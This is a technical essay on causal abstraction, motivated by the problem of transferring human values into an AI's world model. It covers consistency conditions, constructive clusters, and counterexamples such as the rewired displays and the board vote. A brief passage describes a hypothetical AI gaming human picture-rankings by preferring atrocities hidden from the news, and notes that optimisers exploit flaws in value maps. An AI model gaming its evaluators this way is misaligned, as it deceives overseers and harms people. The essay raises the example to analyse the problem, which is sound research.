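# Separate variable clusters and distributed representations in causal abstraction

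## How could causal abstraction connect human values to an AI's model of the world?

Causal abstraction is a formal account of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a finer one. For example, a physicist can describe the gas in a bottle molecule by molecule, or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions can be right. The theory gives the conditions under which both descriptions give the same prediction about the effect of heating the bottle. It came from research on causal inference, and researchers have applied it to weather patterns, brains and artificial neural networks.

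People care about things like warm homes and healthy children, but a capable AI system may plan with a model of the world whose variables look nothing like homes or children. Someone would then have to work out what human values mean in terms of those variables. Causal abstraction is one candidate tool for doing this, which is why it interests AI safety researchers.

### Causal models and interventions

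A causal model consists of variables and mechanisms. Each variable has a range of possible values, and the mechanisms are functions that give each variable its value from the values of the others. For example, a causal model could describe the temperature T of a small flat with a radiator and an oven. R is the number of degrees the radiator adds, and O is the number the oven adds. R and O each lie between 0 and 10 and depend on who turned which knob. The mechanism for T is T = R + O + 12, since the flat would be at 12 degrees with everything off. If R = 3 and O = 5, then T = 20.

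A hard intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, regardless of its usual causes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines it as replacing the variable's mechanism with a constant while leaving every other mechanism unchanged. Setting O to 0 in the flat lowers T to 15. Setting T to 25 does not change R or O, because in this model temperature does not cause heating. Someone who knew only that warm rooms and busy ovens go together could not have predicted this.

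Modelers choose which interventions a model should cover. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) describes a room with two light bulbs and a window. A person can take out the bulbs but has no access to the switch and no curtains to draw, so the model only permits interventions that turn bulbs off.

### The abstraction map and the consistency condition

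The person who lives in the flat may think only about heating (H) and warmth (W), with the mechanism W = H + 12. This is the high-level model, and the one with three variables is the low-level model. An abstraction map, τ, turns each complete low-level state into a high-level state, in this case by τ(R, O, T) = (R + O, T). A second map, ω, turns interventions on the low-level model into interventions on the high-level model.

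The two maps have to satisfy a consistency condition. For every permitted low-level intervention i,

τ(outcome of i in the low-level model) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, describe this as two calculations that must give the same result. Suppose somebody sets the radiator to 0 and the oven to 5. In the first calculation, we use the lower-level model to compute T = 17, then apply τ to the state (0, 5, 17), which gives (5, 17). In the second, we translate the intervention into "set heating to 5" and use the person's own model to compute W = 17, which also gives (5, 17). When the results match for every permitted intervention, Rubenstein and colleagues call this an exact transformation. If chance is involved, the whole probability distributions over outcomes must match.

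Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a map that fails. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and trials of diets that changed it gave contradictory results. On the account they cite, the total is a sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Two diets can raise the total equally but move the risk in opposite directions, so raising total cholesterol has no single effect on heart disease. Adding R and O works in the flat only because a degree from the oven warms the room exactly as much as a degree from the radiator.

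The condition only has to hold for permitted interventions. Turning off the radiator alone has no counterpart in the person's model, since heating could then be anything from 0 to 10 depending on the oven. One can leave such interventions off the permitted list, but a short list makes the condition easy to satisfy. For example, Beckers and Halpern took two unrelated models, gave each a single possible background setting, and permitted nothing except leaving each model alone. They then mapped every state of either model to the one state the other would be in, which makes each model count as an exact transformation of the other.

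Part of their remedy is to derive ω from τ instead of choosing it freely. A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if τ maps the states it leaves open onto exactly those the counterpart leaves open. Setting R to 3 and O to 5 leaves only the temperature open, and setting H to 8 leaves only warmth open, so the two interventions correspond. An abstraction is called strong if this rule permits every intervention on the high-level model.

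Researchers can test these ideas in neural networks because they can read and overwrite every number inside a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Geiger and colleagues argue that claims about a network's structure should therefore meet a stricter experimental standard.

### Values that refer to a different model

In AI research, an agent's ontology is the set of states and objects in its model of the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, asked what happens to a goal when that set changes. In his example, an agent uses a classical model of physics, and its goal is to keep a region at a given temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace the classical model with a quantum one, which may not contain atoms as distinct objects. If it doesn't, the goal is undefined in the new model,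 and the agent cannot plan towards it until somebody or something redefines it in the new terms. De Blanc calls this situation an ontological crisis.

He proposed translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, then applying the old utility function, which scores states. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five positions. He looked for translations in both directions that would let either model approximately simulate the other, by translating a state into the other model, predicting one step there and translating the result back. The best of ten computer searches matched each old end with the corresponding new end and split the new middle position almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old inner positions. The right-hand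 end then scores 1 and every other position scores 0, which preserves the agent's original goal.

But the ends are the easy cases. If the goal had been to stand in the old second position, the new middle position would have scored about one half, and it is not clear that standing there would half-satisfy someone with that goal. De Blanc himself called the method ad hoc, and it is computationally intractable for large ontologies.

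Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the goal of making diamonds to separate two kinds of ignorance. Programmers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of, or they may know and still be unable to find the diamonds inside the agent's model. The second problem may arise first, because a learning system could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

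De Blanc considered one agent whose model changes, whereas Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, considers a person and an AI whose models differ from the start. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which they infer rather than observe directly. The inputs to a person's values are variables in that person's own model. They cannot be sense data, because Wentworth wants strangers he will never meet to be happy, and not just to look happy to him. They cannot be complete physical states of the world either, because people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Some of the things these variables represent may not exist, since a person can value the happiness of ghosts.

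If an AI tries to help a person by using that person's model of the world, it also takes on the person's mistakes, but if it uses its own model, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined. Relying on the person's judgements of how things look does not help much. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. People rank worlds lower when mass graves turn up in the news, so the AI learns to prefer mass killings that stay out of the news.

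Wentworth's pointers problem is to determine which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Causal abstraction suggests that the functions are the components of τ, and that "correspond" means that τ satisfies the consistency condition.

### Carrying a value function across

Given such a map, value transfer takes one line. Let U_H score the states of the person's model. The score of a state s of the AI's model is

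U_L(s) = U_H(τ(s)).

De Blanc's method has this form, with a probabilistic map in place of τ. So does a proposal in a reader's review below *The Pointers Problem*, which composes a reward defined on the person's model with an "interpretation mapping" to that model from a more detailed one.

In the flat example, suppose the person likes 20 degrees and dislikes fuel bills, with U_H(H, W) = 100 − (W − 20)² − 4H. The third column of the table gives the transferred scores. The last column gives the scores under a faulty map, in which heating depends on the radiator but not the oven.

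| Radiator, oven, temperature | Heating, warmth under τ | Score | Score with the faulty map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 20) | (8, 20) | 68 | 88 |
| (3, 3, 18) | (6, 18) | 72 | 84 |
| (0, 5, 17) | (5, 17) | 71 | 91 |
| (0, 8, 20) | (8, 20) | 68 | 100 |

The best state the person can reach is 18 degrees, with a score of 72. Under the faulty map, that state ranks last of the four, and running everything off the oven gets a full score, because the map leaves out the oven's fuel. Both columns use the same value function, so the error comes entirely from the map.

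Every evaluation of this kind is only as good as τ, and a system that searches hard for high scores will tend to find the places where τ is wrong. This is an instance of Goodhart's law. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) concludes from this law that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise.

The consistency condition does catch this particular fault. If the radiator is set to 0 and the oven to 8, the faulty map gives heating of 0 and warmth of 20, but the person's model gives warmth of 12 when heating is 0.

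Some other faulty maps still satisfy the consistency condition. Suppose the AI's model also contains the identical flat next door. A map that uses the neighbour's radiator, oven and thermometer satisfies the condition perfectly for interventions on the neighbour's appliances, but it scores the wrong home. Consistency concerns how variables behave under intervention, so it doesn't establish that the variable labelled "warmth" is the warmth this person cares about.

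Choosing the map τ can also settle questions of value without anybody noticing. An Arbital article gives the example of carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that learned about diamonds before it learned about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 diamonds count as diamonds. The article compares this to the human question of whether a chimpanzee is a person.

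### Whether a suitable map exists

We have some reason to expect that human concepts will be recoverable from an AI's model. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth says he cares about windows and trees and not much about quantum field fluctuations. He conjectures that many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same high-level concepts.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a conditional version in *Natural Latents*. Suppose two agents make the same predictions about two sets of observations, and each agent's latent variable accounts for everything the two sets have in common. The first agent's latent is guaranteed to be a function of the second's, whichever such latent the second agent uses, if and only if the first's can be determined from either set of observations alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets this condition because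 it can be determined from any sizeable portion of the gas. The result is robust to small errors in the conditions.

τ requires a function from the AI's variables to a human concept, so the theorem is encouraging for concepts that resemble temperature. It is unclear how many of the things people value do, and Wentworth and Lorell note that some distributions have no natural latent. The theorem also covers only prediction, not interventions. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* considers the extreme case where human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology, which would make both full value alignment and reliable instruction-following impossible.

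Even if these functions exist, we haven't yet specified which of the AI's variables each one may use. In the flat example, τ computed heating from the radiator and the oven, and warmth from the temperature, so the two concepts shared no low-level variables. But the person presumably cares about dinner too. If we add a concept of cooking, which τ computes from the oven, then switching off the oven affects both heating and cooking. Someone who wants to stop the cooking without changing the heating must also turn up the radiator.

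Constructive abstraction, the standard form of the theory, rules out such a map because it computes each high-level variable from a separate cluster of low-level variables. Geiger and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, since researchers who study neural networks typically think of concepts as spread over overlapping sets of neurons. This raises the question of whether each human concept must have its own separate part of the AI's model before values can safely carry over, or whether concepts may share parts.

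## Why does constructive abstraction give each concept its own cluster of variables?

Beckers and Halpern arrived at separate clusters through a sequence of five definitions, each stricter than the one before. They started with exact transformation and found pairs of models that satisfied it but that nobody would call abstractions of each other. Most of the later definitions exist to exclude particular examples like these, so the examples help explain what the clusters are for.

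### From exact transformation to strong abstraction

An exact transformation compares two models under one probability distribution over background settings, the factors that a model takes as given. Some distributions can hide a difference between the models. Suppose the person in the flat never uses the oven, and the only permitted interventions are on the radiator. The faulty map, in which heating depends on the radiator alone, then passes, because the temperature is R + 12 when O is 0.

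The second definition, uniform transformation, requires the models to match for every distribution over the low-level background settings. The faulty map fails this test. If the oven adds 5 degrees, the temperature is R + 17, but the person's model still gives R + 12. Beckers and Halpern prove that a uniform transformation amounts to having one more function, τ_U, which turns each low-level background setting u into a high-level one. For every u and every permitted intervention i,

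τ(outcome of i in the low-level model, given u) = outcome of ω(i) in the high-level model, given τ_U(u).

So the models have to match case by case, and the probabilities drop out.

This doesn't quite exclude Beckers and Halpern's two unrelated models, each of which was an exact transformation of the other, although they say it does. Their map sends every state of one model to the same state of the other, which works for any distribution. Their third definition, which they call abstraction, does exclude the map, because it requires every high-level state to be the image of at least one low-level state.

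The same condition deals with another of their examples, which adds a switch to an arbitrary model. The new model works as before when the switch is on and behaves arbitrarily when it is off. If τ always gives the switch the value "on", no test reaches the arbitrary behavior, so the model with the switch passes as a uniform transformation of the model without it. But the model with the switch contains more detail than the original, whereas an abstraction should contain less.

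The third definition also derives ω from τ, which prevents the choice of interventions from hiding a difference between models. For example, suppose two models have the same two variables, but X₂ copies X₁ in the first and the variables are unrelated in the second. The only permitted interventions are setting X₁ in the first model and setting both variables to the same value in the second. If ω translates "set X₁ to 1" into "set both to 1", the models match on every permitted intervention, even though X₁ causes X₂ only in the first. Here τ leaves every state unchanged, so the derived ω must leave every intervention unchanged. The models then no longer match, because "set X₁ to 1" affects X₂ only in the first.

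An abstraction in this third sense may still leave out most of the interventions that the high-level model describes. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white, where the high-level variables are the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Fixing the upper count requires fixing all 5,000 pixels in the upper half, 2,500 of which are also in the left half. The left count can then take only 2,501 of its 5,001 values. So no low-level intervention sets the upper count and leaves the left count free to take any of its values, and the abstraction covers only interventions that set both.

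The other example is an object in the earth's gravity. The low-level variables are its speed, height and mass, and the high-level ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass to 2 kg leaves every combination of energies open, since speed and height could still be anything, so the rule for deriving ω translates this intervention as doing nothing. But if the object had a mass of 1 kg before, both energies double. Strong abstraction, the fourth definition, excludes both examples by requiring that every high-level intervention have a low-level counterpart, and that every low-level intervention the rule can translate have the effect its translation predicts.

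Beckers and Halpern see some use for the weaker definition. They call the energy example a sensible and useful abstraction if the only permitted interventions, apart from doing nothing, set speed, height and mass together. In both failures, though, two concepts share variables. Both counts use the upper left quarter of the grid, and both energies use the mass.

### The definition of constructive abstraction

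The fifth definition rules out this kind of sharing. Let the high-level variables be Y₁, …, Yₙ. The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the low-level model if it is a strong abstraction and there is a way to divide the low-level variables into non-overlapping clusters Z₁, …, Zₙ, Zₙ₊₁, with a function τᵢ for each of the first n, such that

τ(v) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ)).

Here v is a complete low-level state and zᵢ is the part of v that lies in cluster Zᵢ. The first n clusters must each contain at least one variable. The last cluster holds the variables that τ ignores, and it may be empty.

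In the flat, Z₁ contains the radiator and the oven, with τ₁ = R + O, and Z₂ contains the temperature, so no variables are left over. If the AI's model also includes the flat next door, the neighbour's radiator, oven and thermometer are left over and go into Z₃.

The last step, from strong to constructive abstraction, isn't needed to rule out a counterexample. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that strong abstractions are already constructive, given a few minor technical conditions. They recommend the constructive form as the cleanest and probably the most common in practice, and all three applications that Rubenstein and colleagues had discussed fit it.

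### Ninety-nine voters

Beckers and Halpern illustrate clustering with an election. Each of 99 voters votes for a proposition (1) or against it (0), and the campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The low-level model has a variable for each vote, X₁ to X₉₉, one for each advertisement, and one for the total. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond to the advertisements with the same probabilities. The high-level model keeps the advertisement variables, replaces the votes with group totals G₁, G₂ and G₃, and replaces the overall total with a variable for which side won.

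Running an advertisement means the same thing in both models, but forcing only voter 3 to vote for the proposition has no high-level counterpart. It leaves G₁ anywhere from 1 to 33, depending on the other 32 voters in the group, whereas a high-level intervention either sets G₁ to one number or leaves all 34 possible totals open. Setting G₁ to a likely number would not help, because forcing voter 3 adds a vote only if she would otherwise have voted against, and nobody can tell from the group total whether she would have.

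Setting the votes of the whole group does have a counterpart. If 20 of the 33 vote for the proposition, G₁ is 20. The 573,166,440 ways to choose the 20 are all equivalent here because the votes affect only the overall total. Adding interventions on whole groups to the permitted list makes the example a constructive abstraction. Each group of voters is a cluster, each advertisement is a cluster of one, and so is the overall total.

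### Two equality tests in a small network

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, build by hand a small neural network with clusters of this kind. The task comes from psychology, where researchers use it to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model has a variable B₁ for whether the first pair is equal, B₂ for whether the second pair is equal, and C for whether B₁ equals B₂. Each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

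The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Let the inputs x₁ to x₄ be 0 or 1. Every later unit applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The first hidden layer is

H₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), H₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), H₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), H₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃).

If x₁ = x₂, then H₁ and H₂ are both 0, and otherwise exactly one of them is 1. Their sum, a, is therefore |x₁ − x₂|. In the same way, b = H₃ + H₄ is |x₃ − x₄|. The second hidden layer computes ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output adds these up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

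Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b).

An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no". The minus signs on the last two weights are easy to miss when copying, so the table also shows the results without them.

| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Y | Y with +0.99 | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.99 | no |
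| equal | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.99 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | yes |

With +0.99, the network gets the last row wrong. The larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, from which this one derives, also has the minus signs in its formula. For inputs of 0 and 1, |a − b| would be enough. The other two terms are needed when objects have other numerical codes, because two mismatched pairs can then differ by different amounts. If a = 3 and b = 1, then |a − b| is 2, which would mean "no", but subtracting 3.96 brings the output back to 0.

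The cluster for B₁ is {H₁, H₂}, and its function checks whether the two values are equal. The cluster for B₂ is {H₃, H₄}. The inputs and the output each correspond to one high-level variable. The four units in the second hidden layer go into the leftover cluster. Everything the output depends on passes through them, but they can be left out of τ because the first hidden layer already determines their values.

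For the input (0, 0, 1, 1), both pairs are equal, so the answer is "yes". Setting B₁ to 0 in the high-level model makes B₁ and B₂ differ, so the answer becomes "no". In the network, the same intervention sets (H₁, H₂) to (1, 0), which makes a = 1 and Y = 0.01, so the answer is again "no". Setting (H₁, H₂) to (0, 1) has the same effect, because the next layer only uses their sum. H₃ and H₄ do not change in either case, so the result of the second equality test stays the same.

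No input produces the state (1, 1), but an experimenter could write it into the network. The equality check would then count the first pair as equal, but a would be 2. With b = 0, the output would be 0.02, or "no", whereas the high-level model gives "yes". Geiger and colleagues therefore define the cluster functions only for values that occur on some input, while Beckers and Halpern's definition covers every value. Under the restricted definition, the correspondence holds for states the network can reach and is undefined for the rest.

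This network has separate clusters because it was designed to have them. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found the two equality tests only after rotating the coordinates of a hidden layer.

### What separate clusters provide

With separate clusters, τ also specifies how to intervene on each concept. A researcher can set a concept to a value by putting its cluster into any state that τᵢ maps to that value, without intervening on the other clusters. Geiger and colleagues state in *Causal Abstraction* that the clusters and their functions together determine both τ and ω. A researcher who has committed to them therefore cannot later choose a translation of the interventions that favors the hypothesis.

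Separate clusters also let us intervene on one concept without directly changing another concept's variables. Interventions on two clusters give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same cluster replaces the first. One concept can still causally affect another, as when turning up the heating warms the flat, but any such effect comes from the model's mechanisms and not from how the intervention was carried out.

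Another of Beckers and Halpern's examples has three low-level variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃, which are each on or off. One concept is on if X₁ or X₃ is on, and the other is on if X₂ or X₃ is on. Neither concept causes the other. If only X₃ is on, both concepts are on, and the only way to turn off the first is to turn off X₃, which also turns off the second. Someone who didn't know about the shared variable might conclude that the first concept causes the second.

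Finally, every combination of high-level values is possible, because each cluster can take any of its values whatever values the others have. This isn't true in the flat if heating and cooking share the oven. No low-level state then has heating at 2 and cooking at 8, because the oven alone contributes 8 to heating. A value function over the person's concepts may well give that combination a high score, and an AI that tried to bring it about would be looking for a state that its model doesn't contain.

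I think of these as three separate benefits, but they all follow from the same fact about non-overlapping sets.

### Merging values as well as variables

Separate clusters do not guarantee a good abstraction. Total cholesterol has its own cluster, LDL and HDL, but is still not a good abstraction of them. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, identify the problem by distinguishing clusters of variables from clusters of values.

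One example is a study of how restaurant meals affect body mass index (BMI). The researchers record the restaurant, the dish, its carbohydrate, fat and protein in grams, and the customer's BMI. Their high-level model leaves out the restaurant and combines the three nutrients into calories (4C + 9F + 4P). The nutrients form a cluster of variables, and all the nutrient combinations that give the same number of calories form a cluster of values. For example, 5 grams of carbohydrate alone and 5 grams of protein alone both come to 20 calories. "Carbohydrate is 5 grams" has no high-level counterpart if the fat and protein are unspecified, because it doesn't determine the number of calories.

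There is one restriction on the clusters of variables. If A affects B and B affects C, then A and C cannot form a cluster that leaves out B, because the cluster would be both a cause and an effect of B.

Xia and Bareinboim call the restriction on clusters of values the abstract invariance condition. If τ maps two low-level states to the same high-level state, then the mechanisms of every cluster must give results for those two states that τ also maps to the same high-level value, whatever the background setting. They prove that a matching high-level model exists only if the low-level model, or one equivalent to it for every causal question, meets this condition.

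In the simplified cholesterol model, LDL and HDL are each high or low. High LDL with low HDL gives a 90% chance of heart disease, and every other combination gives 10%. The sum of LDL and HDL uses the same cluster of variables as the difference, but it breaks the condition because it merges "high LDL, low HDL" with "low LDL, high HDL", which have different effects. Subtracting HDL from LDL works because it only merges "both high" with "both low", which have the same effect.

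Merging values can also make a causal claim more accurate. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecks because the target is crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Merging the shades into "red" removes a distinction that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

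The high-level mechanisms can be wrong even when the clusters are suitable. Xia and Bareinboim describe a cancer drug that patients take in two doses, and the high-level model counts a patient as treated only after both. Wealth goes into the leftover cluster, but wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only the wealthy. Of the patients who take both doses, 85% recover, but only 50% would recover if everyone had to take both. A high-level model fitted to the observed recovery rates therefore wrongly predicts that 85% would recover if everyone were treated. A correct model over the same clusters exists, but it has to account for the influence of wealth without a variable for it.

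In practice, the merged values often do have different effects, since most methods for compressing data discard information that matters later. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of two cheap insurance plans, one of which pays 90% of claims and the other 10%. If a data scientist merges them into "cheap plan", the effect of giving someone a cheap plan becomes ambiguous.

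Xia and Bareinboim solve this by treating the high-level intervention as a random choice between the two plans, weighted by how often each would normally occur. One company sells the good plan four times as often as the bad one, so a cheap plan from that company pays 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74% of claims. The other company has the opposite ratio, which gives 26%. Xia and Bareinboim prove that a high-level model built this way matches the low-level model on every high-level question, as long as we interpret the interventions as weighted choices.

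This has drawbacks. Once the plan is fixed, the company makes no difference in the low-level model, but it does in the high-level model, because it indicates which cheap plan the customer probably has. The answers also depend on current sales. If the first company started selling mostly the bad plan, the effect of "a cheap plan" would change even though neither plan had changed.

Value transfer gives the same score to all the low-level states that τ merges, which can be a problem even when the invariance condition holds. In the flat, 20 degrees gets the same score whether the heat comes from both appliances or only from the oven. If a degree from the oven cost twice as much as a degree from the radiator, someone who dislikes fuel bills would want those states to score differently. Merging them would still satisfy the condition, because both states have the same effect on the temperature and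 neither model has a variable for the bill.

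## Must every faithful abstraction have fixed, separate clusters?

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, given some minor technical conditions that they did not specify. If the conjecture is right, anyone who wants to set each high-level concept individually must also accept separate clusters.

A counterexample to the conjecture would be a strong abstraction whose high-level variables must share low-level ones, and these are hard to find. One researcher, commenting on *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth's review of Beckers and Halpern's paper, writes that he first thought the conjecture was obviously false. But each counterexample he tried either wasn't a strong abstraction or contained a causal loop.

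### Why sharing usually fails

The flat, where heating and cooking share the oven, shows a common problem with overlapping clusters. An intervention that sets heating to 8 has to fix both the radiator and the oven, because heating could still vary if either were free. This also fixes cooking, which is a mistake if heating doesn't cause cooking in the person's model, because setting heating should then not affect cooking.

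Suppose instead that heating does cause cooking. These models have no causal loops, so cooking cannot cause heating, and setting cooking should not change heating. But setting cooking also sets the oven, which changes heating.

*Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) uses this argument to prove the conjecture for linear models. In these models, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, and τ also consists of weighted sums. The proof assumes that no effects cancel out. A thermostat that turned the radiator down by one degree for every degree the oven added would break this assumption. Fixing the oven would then make no difference to heating, and the last step of the argument would fail.

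### Particles and fluids

Wentworth thought the conjecture was probably wrong, and his first example was a fluid. The low-level model treats the fluid as a huge number of particles, like billiard balls, and tracks the position and momentum of each. The high-level model is a standard fluid model, which gives the mass and momentum at each place.

We could also describe the particles themselves by the density of mass and momentum at each point. Physicists call this the Eulerian description and the particle-by-particle one the Lagrangian description. The two carry the same information, except that the Eulerian description doesn't record which identical particle is which. The fluid model has separate clusters in the Eulerian description, since each region of the fluid is a cluster of nearby points, but not in the Lagrangian description, since a particle can move between regions and count towards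 the density of each at different times.

Wentworth later withdrew the example because the fluid model turned out not to be an abstraction of the particle model in Beckers and Halpern's sense. He didn't explain why, but there is at least one reason it can't be a strong abstraction. Suppose we want exactly one particle in a certain region. A hard intervention has to put one particle there and set the position of every other particle outside the region, since a particle left free might turn up inside it. That fixes the density everywhere, whereas the fluid model lets us set the density of one region and leave the others free.

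The example still shows that whether fixed clusters exist can depend on which variables we use to describe the low-level system. No fixed set of particles corresponds to the density at a given place, even though an equivalent description of the system has a variable for that density.

### Three displays with changeable wiring

In Wentworth's replacement example, a permutation scrambles some variables, and the permutation is itself a variable. For instance, three rooms might have temperatures X₁, X₂ and X₃, and three displays might show readings Y₁, Y₂ and Y₃. The wiring, σ, determines which room each display is connected to, so Yᵢ = X_σ(i). If the rooms are at 18, 20 and 23 degrees and the wiring is (2, 3, 1), the displays show 20, 23 and 18.

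The high-level model has the three temperatures, X′₁ to X′₃, and a reading for each room, Z₁ to Z₃, with Zⱼ = X′ⱼ. It leaves out the wiring. The map τ copies the temperatures and takes each room's reading from the display that the wiring assigns to that room. Here Z₁ is the value on display 3, which is 18.

Suppose we want to set room 1's reading to 30 without changing the other readings. We have to fix the wiring and then overwrite whichever display is connected to room 1. Any wiring will do:

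| Wiring | Display to overwrite | Displays 1, 2, 3 | Readings for rooms 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 1) | 3 | 20, 23, 30 | 30, 20, 23 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 1 | 30, 20, 23 | 30, 20, 23 |
| (3, 1, 2) | 2 | 23, 30, 20 | 30, 20, 23 |

Every reading depends on σ, so this τ has no separate clusters. But each reading can still be set individually, as strong abstraction requires.

Wentworth was fairly sure the example is a strong abstraction, and this version meets the definition. The condition it was most likely to fail is the one the gravity example failed, where setting the mass translated as doing nothing but changed both energies. Setting the wiring also translates as doing nothing, because it leaves every combination of readings possible. But here the high-level model does stay the same, because τ uses different displays when the wiring changes. Overwriting display 3 without fixing the wiring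 has no translation, because the new value could belong to any room.

It matters where any noise enters. If each display added its own random error, changing the wiring would change which error affected room 1's reading. The probabilities would stay the same if the errors had the same distribution, but Beckers and Halpern require the models to match case by case.

The high-level model counts as a constructive abstraction if any map τ between the two models has suitable clusters, so Wentworth needed to rule out every other τ. He doubted that a suitable one exists but had no proof that none does.

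For three rooms whose temperatures don't affect each other, a short argument fills the gap:

1. Changing X′₁ has to change Z₁, so Z₁'s cluster must contain a variable that other variables affect. Only the displays qualify. The same applies to Z₂ and Z₃, so each reading gets exactly one display.
2. This leaves the three temperatures and the wiring. The clusters for X′₁, X′₂ and X′₃ need at least one of these each, so there is only one to spare.
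3. Wherever the spare variable goes, there is some room j for which Zⱼ's cluster is a single display, and X′ⱼ's cluster leaves out the wiring and at least one temperature.
4. The wiring can connect that display to a temperature that X′ⱼ's cluster leaves out. Zⱼ and X′ⱼ would then depend on unrelated temperatures, but the high-level model requires them to be equal.

So some strong abstractions aren't constructive, and the conjecture needs at least one technical condition that excludes this example. Assuming that no effects cancel out would exclude it, because the wiring affects both what the displays show and how τ reads them, and these two effects cancel exactly. But I wouldn't call this condition minor, because the example depends on the cancellation. The same cancellation will occur in any system that stores information in changeable locations and keeps track of those locations.

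### Letting the clusters depend on the state

Along with the fluid example, Wentworth suggested weakening the definition of constructive abstraction so that the clusters can depend on the low-level model's state. The cluster for a region's density would then be whichever particles are in that region at the time. He knew of no counterexample to the conjecture under this weaker definition, though he hadn't looked for one systematically.

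The weaker definition fits the displays well. When the wiring is (2, 3, 1), the clusters for Z₁, Z₂ and Z₃ are displays 3, 1 and 2, respectively. When it is (1, 2, 3), they are displays 1, 2 and 3. The clusters never overlap within a state, and the wiring determines them but isn't part of any of them.

The proposal must limit what else can depend on the state. If the functions τᵢ could also change with the state, each could output the right answer for the current state, and every map would qualify. The displays example works with fixed functions, since τ always copies the number from the selected display.

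State-dependent clusters also make mistakes easier. Suppose the wiring never changed while a researcher studied the system, and she concluded that display 3 always showed room 1's reading. Her map would pass every test she ran. But if she used the map to transfer the values of someone who cared only about room 1, it would score the wrong room after the wiring changed.

### Two ways to count a board's votes

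In Xia and Bareinboim's board example, two high-level variables are computed from the same three low-level variables. A company's board consists of Alice, the CEO, and two vice presidents, Bob and Charlie. The low-level variables are their votes, A, B and C, each of which can be for (+1), against (−1) or an abstention (0). One high-level variable, X, is the majority vote of all three. The other, Z, is Alice's vote unless she abstains, in which case it is the majority vote of Bob and Charlie. If Alice votes for a policy and the other two vote against it, X is −1 and Z is +1.

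Both variables depend on all three votes, so they don't have separate clusters. Letting the clusters change with the state doesn't separate them either. If Bob and Charlie vote in opposite directions, X and Z both equal Alice's vote, which can belong to only one of the two clusters.

Xia and Bareinboim think this could still be a sensible abstraction, but they argue that without clusters it is unclear which causal quantities correspond. For example, what does making Alice vote for the policy mean in terms of X and Z?

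Beckers and Halpern's rule fails here because it translates two interventions with different effects on X into the same high-level intervention. Making Alice vote for the policy fixes Z at +1 and leaves X free to take any value, so the rule translates it as "set Z to +1". Making Alice vote for and Bob vote against also fixes Z at +1 and leaves Charlie's vote to decide X, so it has the same translation. Suppose that, left alone, Bob would vote for and Charlie against. The first intervention produces the votes (+1, +1, −1), so X is +1. The second produces (+1, −1, −1), so X is −1. No high-level model can give both results for the same intervention.

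The board is therefore not a strong abstraction, and it isn't a counterexample to the conjecture. It supports Xia and Bareinboim's worry about this map, but the displays show that the worry doesn't apply to some maps without clusters. Xia and Bareinboim suggest putting all three votes into one cluster with a single high-level variable if nobody needs to ask about X and Z separately. That variable could have seven values, one for each pair of X and Z values that can occur.

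The board also shows why the proof for linear models doesn't extend easily. That proof requires that a concept can be set only by fixing every variable it depends on, but Alice can set Z whatever the others do.

### Allowing more than hard interventions

In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) say they have examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive. In one of them, two concepts correspond to perpendicular directions that don't line up with the low-level variables. For instance, if the low-level variables are A and B, the concepts might be P = A + B and Q = A − B. If A is 3 and B is 1, then P is 4 and Q is 2. To raise P to 10 without changing Q, we would have to set A to 6 and B to 4.

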